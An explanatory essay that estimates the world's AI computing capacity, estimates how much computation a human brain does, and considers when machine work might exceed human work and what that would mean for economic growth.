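# Global computing capacity compared with human thought: when machine work could exceed human work, and what follows for economic growth

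## What is compared when computers are set against human minds

Global computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic the world's computers could do each second if they all ran at full speed. Forecasters and economists compare it with human thought because AI systems now do work that only people used to do, and the hardware limits how much of that work can go on at once. They ask how many people all the world's AI chips would be equivalent to if they ran software as efficient as a human brain, and in which year that number would exceed the human population.

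*Global computing capacity* is an early version of this comparison, an estimate for the end of 2015 that AI Impacts has since marked as out of date. AI Impacts assumed that all the world's computing hardware could be used to run minds about as efficient as ours, and divided its total capacity by an estimate of what one brain computes. The result was a number of extra minds, which AI Impacts expressed as an addition to the world's population. More recent versents often count only specialised AI chips, and some leave out the brain and estimate how many workers the chips could replace.

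Dividing the computing capacity of hardware by that of a brain gives a number of brain-equivalents, which is still a measure of hardware. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) treats this number as "a rough yardstick rather than a claim about minds". That seems right, because estimates of a brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude. Counting minds would be harder. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) describes one model, running on one cluster of chips, that converses as a hundred different virtual friends and could be counted as one individual or as a hundred. Measuring the amount of computing or work avoids having to decide how many minds there are.

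### The units

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.4 by 2.35. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine can do each second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 per second at 16-bit precision, which means each number is stored in sixteen binary digits. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 30 million years to do as many as the chip does in one second.

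Two FLOP/s figures are comparable only at the same numerical precision. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, but as Shiller notes, each of those operations is less useful to the program that uses it. Mixing precisions can make a comparison wrong by a factor of two or four in either direction.

H100-equivalents avoid some of this difficulty by giving different makes of chip a common unit. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses 8-bit figures because it understands that AI companies now run their models with 8-bit numbers, and that the major labs also train with them. The 10^15 above is a 16-bit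 figure, but it is compatible with the 8-bit figures because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the peak rate of any make of chip, so the ratio between two chips stays about the same.

Computing capacity is the FLOP/s that a stock of hardware could deliver at full use. The operations it performs are another matter. A taxi has a top speed and it has a yearly mileage, and nobody would work out the second from the first without asking how long the taxi stands at the rank. The difference can be very large. Vipul Naik, whose 2014 guess AI Impacts quotes, put the capacity of all the world's computers at about a hundred times the computation they were doing. (AI Impacts thought his capacity figure far too high, since that much hardware would have cost an implausible share of world output, so the ratio is only a guess too.)

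Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak capacity that does useful calculation. An Epoch AI essay on how many workers AI chips could replace assumes utilisation of 5% to 30% for chips that are busy answering users. These figures are low partly because, when a model writes with a long document in its input, the chip often spends its time fetching numbers from memory and has little to calculate in the meantime.

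Training an AI model and running the finished model, which is called inference, both use computing power, but only inference does the work the model was built for. The essay estimates that OpenAI uses about 44% of its computing for inference and the rest for training and experiments, so counting all the company's chips would give more than twice the computing available for work.

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. A 300-word letter comes to roughly 400 tokens.

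### From capacity to value

Hardware interests economists as a proxy for something harder to count, namely what machines get done and what it is worth. The inference has four links: capacity, operations used, tasks completed, value produced. With everything counted over the same stretch of time, one can write it as a product:

value = capacity × (operations used ÷ capacity) × (tasks completed ÷ operations used) × (value ÷ tasks completed)

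This is true by construction, because the terms cancel, but it is useful for showing where the assumptions are. Tripling capacity triples value only if the three ratios stay the same, and a tenfold error in any one of them makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

**Capacity.** Epoch AI's database can overstate working capacity. It aims to count chips that are ready for installation, some of which are not yet running in any data centre, and chips rarely reach the speed on their specification sheet. It also makes no explicit deduction for retired chips, though these are a small part of a stock growing this fast. However, the database leaves out phones and ordinary computers, which can also run AI models, and this omission understates capacity.

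**Operations used.** Chips may sit idle, wait for data, or do unrelated work. Shiller thinks most existing capacity will probably sit idle. Owners may find it worth keeping processors ready for occasional jobs, and he imagines powerful chips in everybody's phone that do something demanding once every five or ten minutes. Sharma calls his brain-equivalents ceilings on what the hardware could support, and any figure that starts from peak speed is best read the same way.

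**Tasks completed.** Operations turn into tasks at no fixed rate, and current models can't do some tasks however many operations they use. The first step, converting operations into tokens, is fairly mechanical. To produce one token, a model needs about two operations for each parameter in use. Parameters are the numbers a model acquires in training. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. An H100 at 10% utilisation does 10^14 useful operations a second, so it would produce 500 tokens a second, or about 375 words.

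It is much less clear how much work those words represent. Epoch AI observes that GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest; for other jobs, the ratio of tokens to thinking time is quite different. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6, one of the most capable models, still fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

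Comparing computers with brains assumes "software as efficient as a brain", meaning software that gets as much done per FLOP as a person does on every kind of task a person can do. No such software exists yet. Today's models may get more done per operation than a brain on some tasks and nothing done on others. A number of brain-equivalents therefore describes what the hardware might support with the right software, which may be far from what it supports now.

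**Value produced.** A finished task may add little to output if something else holds up the result. A contract that a model drafts in a minute is worth no more than one that took a day if both then wait two weeks for a signature. Chan and colleagues make the related point that success on benchmarks may not raise productivity in real work. A count of digital workers is also a poor forecast of lost jobs, because a digital worker, in Epoch AI's sense, matches a person only on the tasks AI can already do, and most jobs also contain tasks it can't.

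### Which humans

Writers on the subject compare machines with at least three human totals, and a claim that AI will soon "exceed humanity" can refer to any of them.

The largest group for comparison is all living people, about 8 billion. It is the natural one to compare with computing capacity measured in brain-equivalents, and the easiest to count. It is also the least closely tied to economic output, since it includes infants, retired people and everyone whose job is mainly physical.

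Milkweed's *Compute as People* compares the labour that the stock of AI chips could supply with that of the roughly 1 billion people paid for mental work. That round number is a rough estimate. Forrester's *The Global Information Worker Population Swells To 1.25 Billion In 2018*, a market-research note, gets a slightly higher figure by counting anyone who uses a phone, tablet or PC for work for an hour or so a day, which could include a courier following a map on his phone. Forrester counted 478 million in 2012, and the rise since then probably owes more to the spread of devices than to growth in mental work.

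The world has about 10 million researchers, an estimate accurate enough for an order-of-magnitude comparison. UNESCO, the UN agency that collects science statistics, reported 1,410 researchers per million people in 2015 (the figures are on IndexMundi's *World* page), which works out to a little over 10 million. But UNESCO also reported 7.8 million full-time equivalents for 2013, a figure cited in *Counting Researchers* (Ayan, Haak and Ginther, 2021). Two years of growth can't plausibly explain the gap. According to Our World in Data, the world rate is a weighted average of national surveys, so the choice of countries and weights may explain part of it. Ayan and colleagues add that any such total depends on how researchers are defined, whether by training, degree, field, employer or what they produce.

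The date when machine minds outnumber human minds shifts by years depending on which human total is used. If the number of machine minds grows by a factor *g* each year, the number of years it takes to grow from one total to a larger one is log(larger ÷ smaller) ÷ log(*g*). The table applies this formula to a single machine count that starts equal to the number of researchers in the world, and it assumes the human totals stay constant.

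| Human total | Rough size | Matching machine measure | Years to reach it, doubling yearly | Years to reach it, tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10 million | AI research effort | 0 | 0 |
| People paid for mental work | 1 billion | Digital workers | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| All living brains | 8 billion | Brain-equivalents | 9.6 | 6.1 |

The actual crossing dates may come in a different order, because each human total is compared with a different measure of machine work. The number of brain-equivalents depends on hardware and on a guess about how much computing neurons do. If that guess is low enough, the number could pass 8 billion before AI can do any researcher's whole job. The number of digital workers depends on how much AI has to be running to match one person on the tasks AI can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) measures AI research effort by the number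 of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. That effort depends on how good the systems are at research and on how many of them their owners assign to it.

The estimated date when machine work exceeds human work also depends on working hours. A week has 168 hours and an employee works perhaps 40 of them, so a machine that matches one employee hour for hour and never stops does the work of about four. If the stock of computing capacity triples every year, this difference alone shifts the date by more than a year, and authors don't always say whether they adjust for it.

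Narrower comparisons give even earlier dates. Chan and colleagues compare the computing capacity of a single AI developer with the thousands of researchers such companies employ.

### Why the date matters for growth

A country can't double its workforce in a year. A child born today will start work in about two decades, and training a researcher takes longer. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that total research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, a rate at which it takes more than fourteen years to double.

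AI computing capacity is growing much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold in just over four years. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take a little over three years, though rapid growth is easier for one company starting from a small base.

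This difference is the core of the argument that AI could bring much faster economic growth. If a shortage of labour holds growth back and AI can fully substitute for people, the workforce can grow as fast as the stock of chips. But where AI can't do some necessary part of the work, people remain the scarce input and extra chips add much less.

If AI can fully substitute for human researchers, its effect on total research effort is small at first and then grows quickly. Suppose human research effort starts at 100 and grows 5% a year, while AI research effort starts at 1 and triples each year. After one year, the total has risen from 101 to 108, or about 7%, and few people outside the field would notice AI's contribution. The two are equal a little over four years from the start. Over the following year, the total slightly more than doubles, because AI effort triples while human effort still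 grows 5%.

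## How much computing capacity the world has

Researchers have estimated the world's computing capacity by listing its machines, by dividing spending on hardware by the price of computing, and by adding up sales of AI chips. Their estimates range from less than 10^15 operations per second in 1986 to about 2 × 10^22 at the end of 2025. These methods don't all count the same hardware or the same kind of operation, so dividing a late figure by an early one only roughly measures growth.

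### Listing the machines

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) gives the earliest of these estimates. It covers 1986 to 2007 and measures computing in instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a computer program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory.

Hilbert and López gave fuller totals in a 2012 article, which AI Impacts quotes. They inventoried 60 categories of technology and estimated the world's computing capacity at 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986, 2.25 × 10^16 in 1993, 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000 and 1.96 × 10^20 in 2007. By these estimates, capacity grew by a factor of about 270,000 in 21 years, or 81% a year.

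The total combines general-purpose machines, such as personal computers, with application-specific ones, such as graphics processors, which do a single kind of job. Application-specific capacity grew 86% a year and general-purpose capacity 61% (58% in the 2011 paper). These rates imply that general-purpose machines had nearly two-fifths of the capacity in 1986, but that by 2007 application-specific machines had 32 times as much capacity as general-purpose ones.

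This matters for comparisons with human thought because a chip that can only decode a phone signal can't run a mind, however fast it is. The general-purpose figure therefore seems the better one to use for 2007. The Kurzweil Library (2011) reports it as 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the combined total. According to a passage that Mother Jones (2011) reprinted, Hilbert and López thought this was in the same range as the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain each second, which they put at 10^17.

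AI Impacts treats an instruction as similar to a FLOP. That is acceptable for the computers of 2007, but one instruction on a modern AI chip can multiply a whole block of numbers, so the inventory's unit, the instruction, doesn't work for today's hardware.

### Dividing spending by price

Nobody has to count machines to use AI Impacts' method for the end of 2015. It needs a figure for yearly spending on hardware, a price, and a guess at how long hardware lasts:

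capacity = (yearly spending ÷ price per GFLOPS) × years of service

AI Impacts estimated 2015 hardware spending at $300 billion to $1,500 billion. The range is wide because market-research figures differ widely. One series from the data company Statista gives $1,075 billion for 2015, while another Statista forecast gives about $447 billion for 2016. The cheapest hardware in April 2015 cost around $3 per GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s). At that price, $300 billion buys 100 billion GFLOPS, or 10^20 FLOP/s, and $1,500 billion buys 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If hardware lasts three years and each year's purchases are equal, the total stock is three times as large, or 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

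Purchases were probably growing, though, which lowers the estimate because earlier years then add less to the stock. If purchases doubled every year, three years' worth would be 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 times the latest year's purchases, rather than 3 times. Much hardware also costs more than the cheapest kind, which lowers the estimate further. Other factors raise it, since machines may last longer than three years and prices fell during 2015. AI Impacts guessed that the net correction was downwards by less than a factor of four, which puts the low end at 7.5 × 10^19.

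AI Impacts then raised the low end to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, because Hilbert and López had already found that much capacity in 2007 and the world was unlikely to have lost hardware since. Its published range is 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Only the high end comes from the spending calculation, so the low end can't serve as an independent check on Hilbert and López's inventory.

The same prices rule out most of Vipul Naik's 2014 guess of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. Hardware that costs $3 per GFLOPS and lasts three years costs $1 per GFLOPS per year. Maintaining 10^22 FLOP/s (10^13 GFLOPS), the bottom of Naik's range, would therefore cost $10 trillion a year, or around 13% of world output, which was about $80 trillion. The top of his range would cost more than twelve times world output. AI Impacts' own range would cost 0.3% to 1.9% of world output.

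I find no easy way around this for the top of the range.

The calculation uses the cheapest hardware on the market, so if the world's stock includes more expensive machines, the capacity Naik estimates would cost even more. The low end of his range could be right only if much of the world's capacity was in chips several times cheaper per operation than the best graphics cards.

Compared with the 2007 inventory, the 2015 estimate implies growth of 0% to 25% a year, far below the 61% and 86% of the two decades before. AI Impacts suggested that hardware prices had stopped falling so fast or that spending had dropped, but was unsure. A mismatch between the two estimates seems at least as likely. Nearly all of the 2007 total comes from application-specific machines, while the 2015 total is the capacity the money would have bought in graphics cards. If the 2007 figure is limited to general-purpose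 machines, at 6.4 × 10^18, the same 2015 range implies growth of 47% to 83% a year, and the slowdown disappears.

AI Impacts (2016) now labels its estimate out of date, warns that it may have been inaccurate even for 2015, and directs readers to its later analysis, *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). GPUs are graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs, and TPUs are Google's own AI chips. The later analysis also starts from spending, but it multiplies each year's GPU sales by that year's computing per dollar and by the share of chips still working, assuming that a GPU lasts six years on average. The result is 4.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with bounds of 1.4 × 10^21 and 7.8 × 10^21, and TPUs make up less than 1% of it. The market reports behind the figure appear to include the graphics units inside Apple devices, so a good deal of this capacity was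 probably in people's personal devices.

### Adding up chip sales

Epoch AI counts only specialised AI chips and bases its estimates on the accounts of the companies that design them. For Nvidia, it splits the data-centre division's revenue between chip models, using the company's remarks to investors, then divides by price to get the number of chips. It estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips at roughly $43,000 each, for $23 billion. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so these sales added 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

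The figures for other companies are less certain. Google makes TPUs mainly for itself, so Epoch AI infers their number from the accounts of Broadcom, a supplier. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon, which rest on indirect evidence, and it warns readers not to take the intervals for Huawei's chips too literally. In most intervals for single entries, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

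Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first total for cumulative AI chip sales, more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates its publication to January 8, 2026, when the Nvidia data ran only to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) includes the rest of the year and puts the total at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025.

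Buyers had not yet switched on all of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running at that point, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. At 10^15 FLOP/s each at 16-bit precision, all 20 million could perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and the running chips between 1.2 and 1.6 × 10^22.

By coincidence, the number of physical chips is also about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The stock includes many older or weaker chips that each count as a fraction of an H100, and newer ones that each count as two or more. Nvidia sold about half of the chips, and these provide over 66% of the capacity.

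AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, put the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025. That is close to the figure of about 9.5 million implied by Epoch AI's quarterly data for the end of March 2025. Both estimates probably draw on Nvidia's revenue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Lists of known AI clusters give much lower totals because they capture only 10% to 20% of capacity.

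### How fast the stock has grown

| Date | Hardware counted | Operations per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | General-purpose and application-specific machines | 7.3 × 10^14 instructions | Hilbert and López, quoted by AI Impacts |
| 2007 | The same | 1.96 × 10^20 instructions | Hilbert and López, quoted by AI Impacts |
| End of 2015 | All computing hardware | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP | AI Impacts |
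| Early 2023 | GPUs and TPUs, apparently including consumer devices | 4.0 × 10^21 FLOP, mostly at 32-bit | AI Impacts |
| End of 2025 | AI chips sold since 2022 | 2 × 10^22 FLOP at 16-bit | Calculated from Epoch AI |

Growth rates are more reliable when calculated within one dataset than between rows of this table. The best-known figure for AI chips is 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI got it by fitting an exponential curve to the capacity sold each quarter, so it describes growth in sales. The total stock of capacity grows at the same rate only if sales have been growing at a steady rate for some time.

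In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions to computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means they doubled every nine months. They had grown roughly 6-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2.5-fold rate is a better basis for extrapolating from today than the 3.3-fold average, which includes that surge. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

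After a surge in sales, each quarter's sales are large compared with everything sold before, so the stock keeps growing quickly for a while even if sales growth slows. In 2025, new capacity rose 2.7-fold on the year before while the stock tripled. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Extrapolating from the 16 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025, this rate would give about 42 million a year later. Consistent with this, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for the same quarter of 2025.

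This growth comes more from higher spending than from better chips. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been rising about 70% a year, while the computing power AI chips provide per dollar has historically risen about 30% a year. Together, these rates imply that new capacity would grow 2.2-fold a year, somewhat less than the 2.7-fold rise in 2025. Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

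Growth has been slower over a longer period. An earlier Epoch AI count, which covered only Nvidia chips, found that capacity had grown 2.3-fold (130%) a year since 2019. That is still faster than the 81% a year in Hilbert and López's inventory, but AI chips started from a very small base. Total computing capacity, including billions of ordinary computers, has almost certainly grown more slowly than AI capacity.

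### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Perhaps a third of China's capacity was smuggled in, though the estimate of the smuggled amount ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

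Owners rent much of this hardware to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, while Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has to share its parent company's chips with paying cloud customers and with the rest of Google. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of what five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
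|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into computing capacity using the specifications of the chips OpenAI is likely to have had. Press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 imply a broadly similar figure, assuming plausible rental prices. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend on how the parent companies divide their chips, and outsiders know much less about that.

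The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the running stock if chips take three months to install and 51% if they take six. The rest serves smaller AI companies, users of freely available models, and systems that generate images or study proteins. A sizeable part runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. By outside estimates, recommender systems used about half of Meta's AI capacity in mid-2025.

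The chips that run recommender systems don't replace existing workers, because no company would have hired people to rank a billion people's feeds every day. Their owners could move them to other work, and Meta seems to have done some of that since late 2025. A figure based on the whole stock of chips is therefore best read as the capacity the world could assign to AI labour. At the end of 2025, no single developer was running more than about 15% of that stock.

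### What the sales count leaves out

Epoch AI's count excludes phones, ordinary computers, general-purpose servers, and Nvidia's gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars. It also excludes smaller makers of AI chips and anything sold before 2022. These last two omissions matter little, because the five companies it covers account for the large majority of AI capacity and recent sales far exceed older ones.

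Consumer hardware is a much larger omission. Epoch AI's entries to the end of March 2023 add up to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit. AI Impacts' figure for all GPUs and TPUs at that time is ten times as high, so most of the world's GPU capacity in early 2023 was in hardware that Epoch AI doesn't count. The stock of AI chips has since grown about fiftyfold, and consumer hardware can't have grown nearly as much.

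A count of AI chips, which leaves out phones and laptops, is the better guide to how much AI work is possible now. A phone has too little memory for the largest models, and millions of home computers joined by ordinary internet connections would be a poor substitute for a data centre. But an estimate of how many brains the world's hardware could match in principle, with whatever software turns out to be possible, should include phones and laptops.

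### How precision changes the total

The total computing capacity of the same 20 million H100-equivalents varies by a factor of about twenty depending on numerical precision. They provide 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and about 4 × 10^22 at 8-bit. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that specialised 16-bit circuits are roughly ten times as fast as traditional 32-bit arithmetic, so at 32-bit, the usual precision for AI work a decade ago, the total would be only about 2 × 10^21.

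The choice of precision can reverse a comparison. AI Impacts' figure of 4.0 × 10^21 for early 2023 is almost entirely 32-bit. The AI chips of 2025 have five times that capacity when counted at 16-bit, but only half of it at 32-bit. The 16-bit comparison overstates the AI chips' advantage, since many consumer GPUs can also run faster at lower precision.

Counting in H100-equivalents mostly avoids the problem, except for some older chips. For example, Google's TPU v4 counts as about 0.14 of an H100 in Epoch AI's data, which use 8-bit speeds, but its 16-bit speed is about 0.28 of an H100's. These chips are now too small a part of the stock to affect the total much.

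Comparing chips at different numerical precisions can also distort growth rates. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law", a claim, named after Nvidia's chief executive, that the company's chips are improving rapidly, for comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. This nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Number formats can't keep shrinking, and Epoch AI thinks developers had already taken most of the easy gains by 2025, so a forecaster who extends such a trend is relying on gains that have largely run out.

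FLOP/s can also understate progress. Faster memory and faster links between chips reduce the time a chip spends waiting for data, so it does more work at the same peak speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for both, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's FLOP/s had grown 2.6-fold.

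## How much computing a human brain does

Published estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. This range comes from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a 2015 literature review updated in 2019, and includes some estimates that AI Impacts didn't find credible. Much of the spread arises because researchers were answering different questions, so the range isn't an error bar around a single quantity. Some estimated the computing needed to simulate the brain's cells or the molecules inside them, while others estimated what was needed to do the brain's tasks by any method.

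The answers to these two questions can differ greatly. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers. A computer needs one FLOP to do this, while a person doing it in their head uses a great many nerve impulses. A program that simulated the person's neurons would have to reproduce all those impulses, which would take trillions of operations.

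### Simulating the cells

The cost of a simulation depends on what it leaves out. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software. They estimated the computing required at several levels of detail:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their impulses | 10^18 |
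| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10^22 |
| Chemistry within cells | 10^25 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most attendees thought the computing needed was between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP per second. Carlsmith suspects that strong selection effects shaped who attended. He also thinks the 10^18 figure doesn't fit the method used for the rest of the table. With 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per synapse at each time step and 1,000 time steps a second, the result should be 10^19 FLOP per second.

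The highest estimates in the literature generally come from modelling the brain down to its molecules. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, for example, estimated that a real-time molecular simulation would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Such figures matter for copying a brain faithfully, but they are a poor guide to what AI needs, since nobody has shown that a machine must track individual molecules to write a letter or plan a journey.

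### Having enough FLOP/s for the same tasks

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), his shorter account of the work, compares this to planning a bridge when you know of only one existing bridge. If you count its bricks, you learn how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

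He used four methods:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Physical limit | The brain's 20 watts of power | At most about 10^19 to 7 × 10^21, with further assumptions |
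| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | From under 10^14 up to 3 × 10^17 |

### Counting signals between neurons

The mechanistic method gets the most weight from Carlsmith. Neurons send each other brief electrical impulses, called spikes. A spike travels to the neuron's synapses, which are its junctions with other neurons, and there it makes each receiving neuron a little more or less likely to fire. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

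FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. One FLOP per spike might be enough because spikes don't vary in size, so the computer only has to add the connection's strength to the receiving neuron's running total. The low estimate is therefore 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^13 FLOP/s.

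For the high estimate, Carlsmith allows 100 FLOP per spike because real synapses are more complicated than this. One published model, which spreads the effect of each spike over 20 milliseconds, uses 40 FLOP per spike. The result is 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. Taking the midpoint of each input on a logarithmic scale gives 10^15 FLOP/s.

The firing rate explains much of the difference from earlier estimates of the same kind. In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil assumed 10^14 connections, each making 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 a second. With Carlsmith's firing rates and one calculation per spike, the same connections would make only 10^13 to 10^14. The lower rates seem better supported, because spikes use energy. A 2003 study that Carlsmith relies on estimated an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and calculated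 that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

Kurzweil also gave a much higher figure in 2005, an upper bound of 10^19 calculations a second for simulating a person's brain closely enough to reproduce their personality. He allowed 1,000 calculations each time a spike reaches a synapse, to cover interactions in the dendrites, the branches where neurons receive signals.

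Besides simulating synapses, a model has to work out when each neuron fires. Very simple models do this with about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, while the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how charged atoms flow through the cell's membrane, need about a million. With 10^11 neurons, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith says he didn't choose the low and high values independently. The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate, but he thinks several models of it fit in the same range.

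Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other ways of signalling add much computing. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, and some of them probably process information. But by one estimate, each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia don't do most of the brain's computing.

The range could still be too low. It assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models allow. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Their network used around 10^10 FLOP/s, which would imply 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. But a much smaller network might reproduce the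 behaviour too.

The range may also be too high. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's activity, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. Evolution had to build the brain from cells, within tight limits on energy and volume, and couldn't redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith finds these arguments stronger than the ones for a higher figure, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary.

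### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind in 1988. He reckoned that a computer would need 10^9 calculations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

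Moravec's figure is lower than Kurzweil's partly because Moravec assumed that programmers could find shortcuts for many things the brain does the hard way. The Foresight Institute calls Kurzweil's estimates the conservative baseline because they rest on the assumption that AI will need simulation at the level of neurons.

Moravec's estimate counts only the retina's detection of edges and motion, but the retina also does other things, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different light levels. Neural networks that predict the retina's output spike by spike need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times his figure. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the multiplier ranges from 10^3 to 10^6 depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

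Carlsmith's other functional estimate uses EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In the middle case, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100, to 10^12 FLOP/s, because people recognise more kinds of thing and cope better with unfamiliar pictures. Carlsmith also assumes in this case that classifying images takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's. Dividing 10^12 by the brain shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

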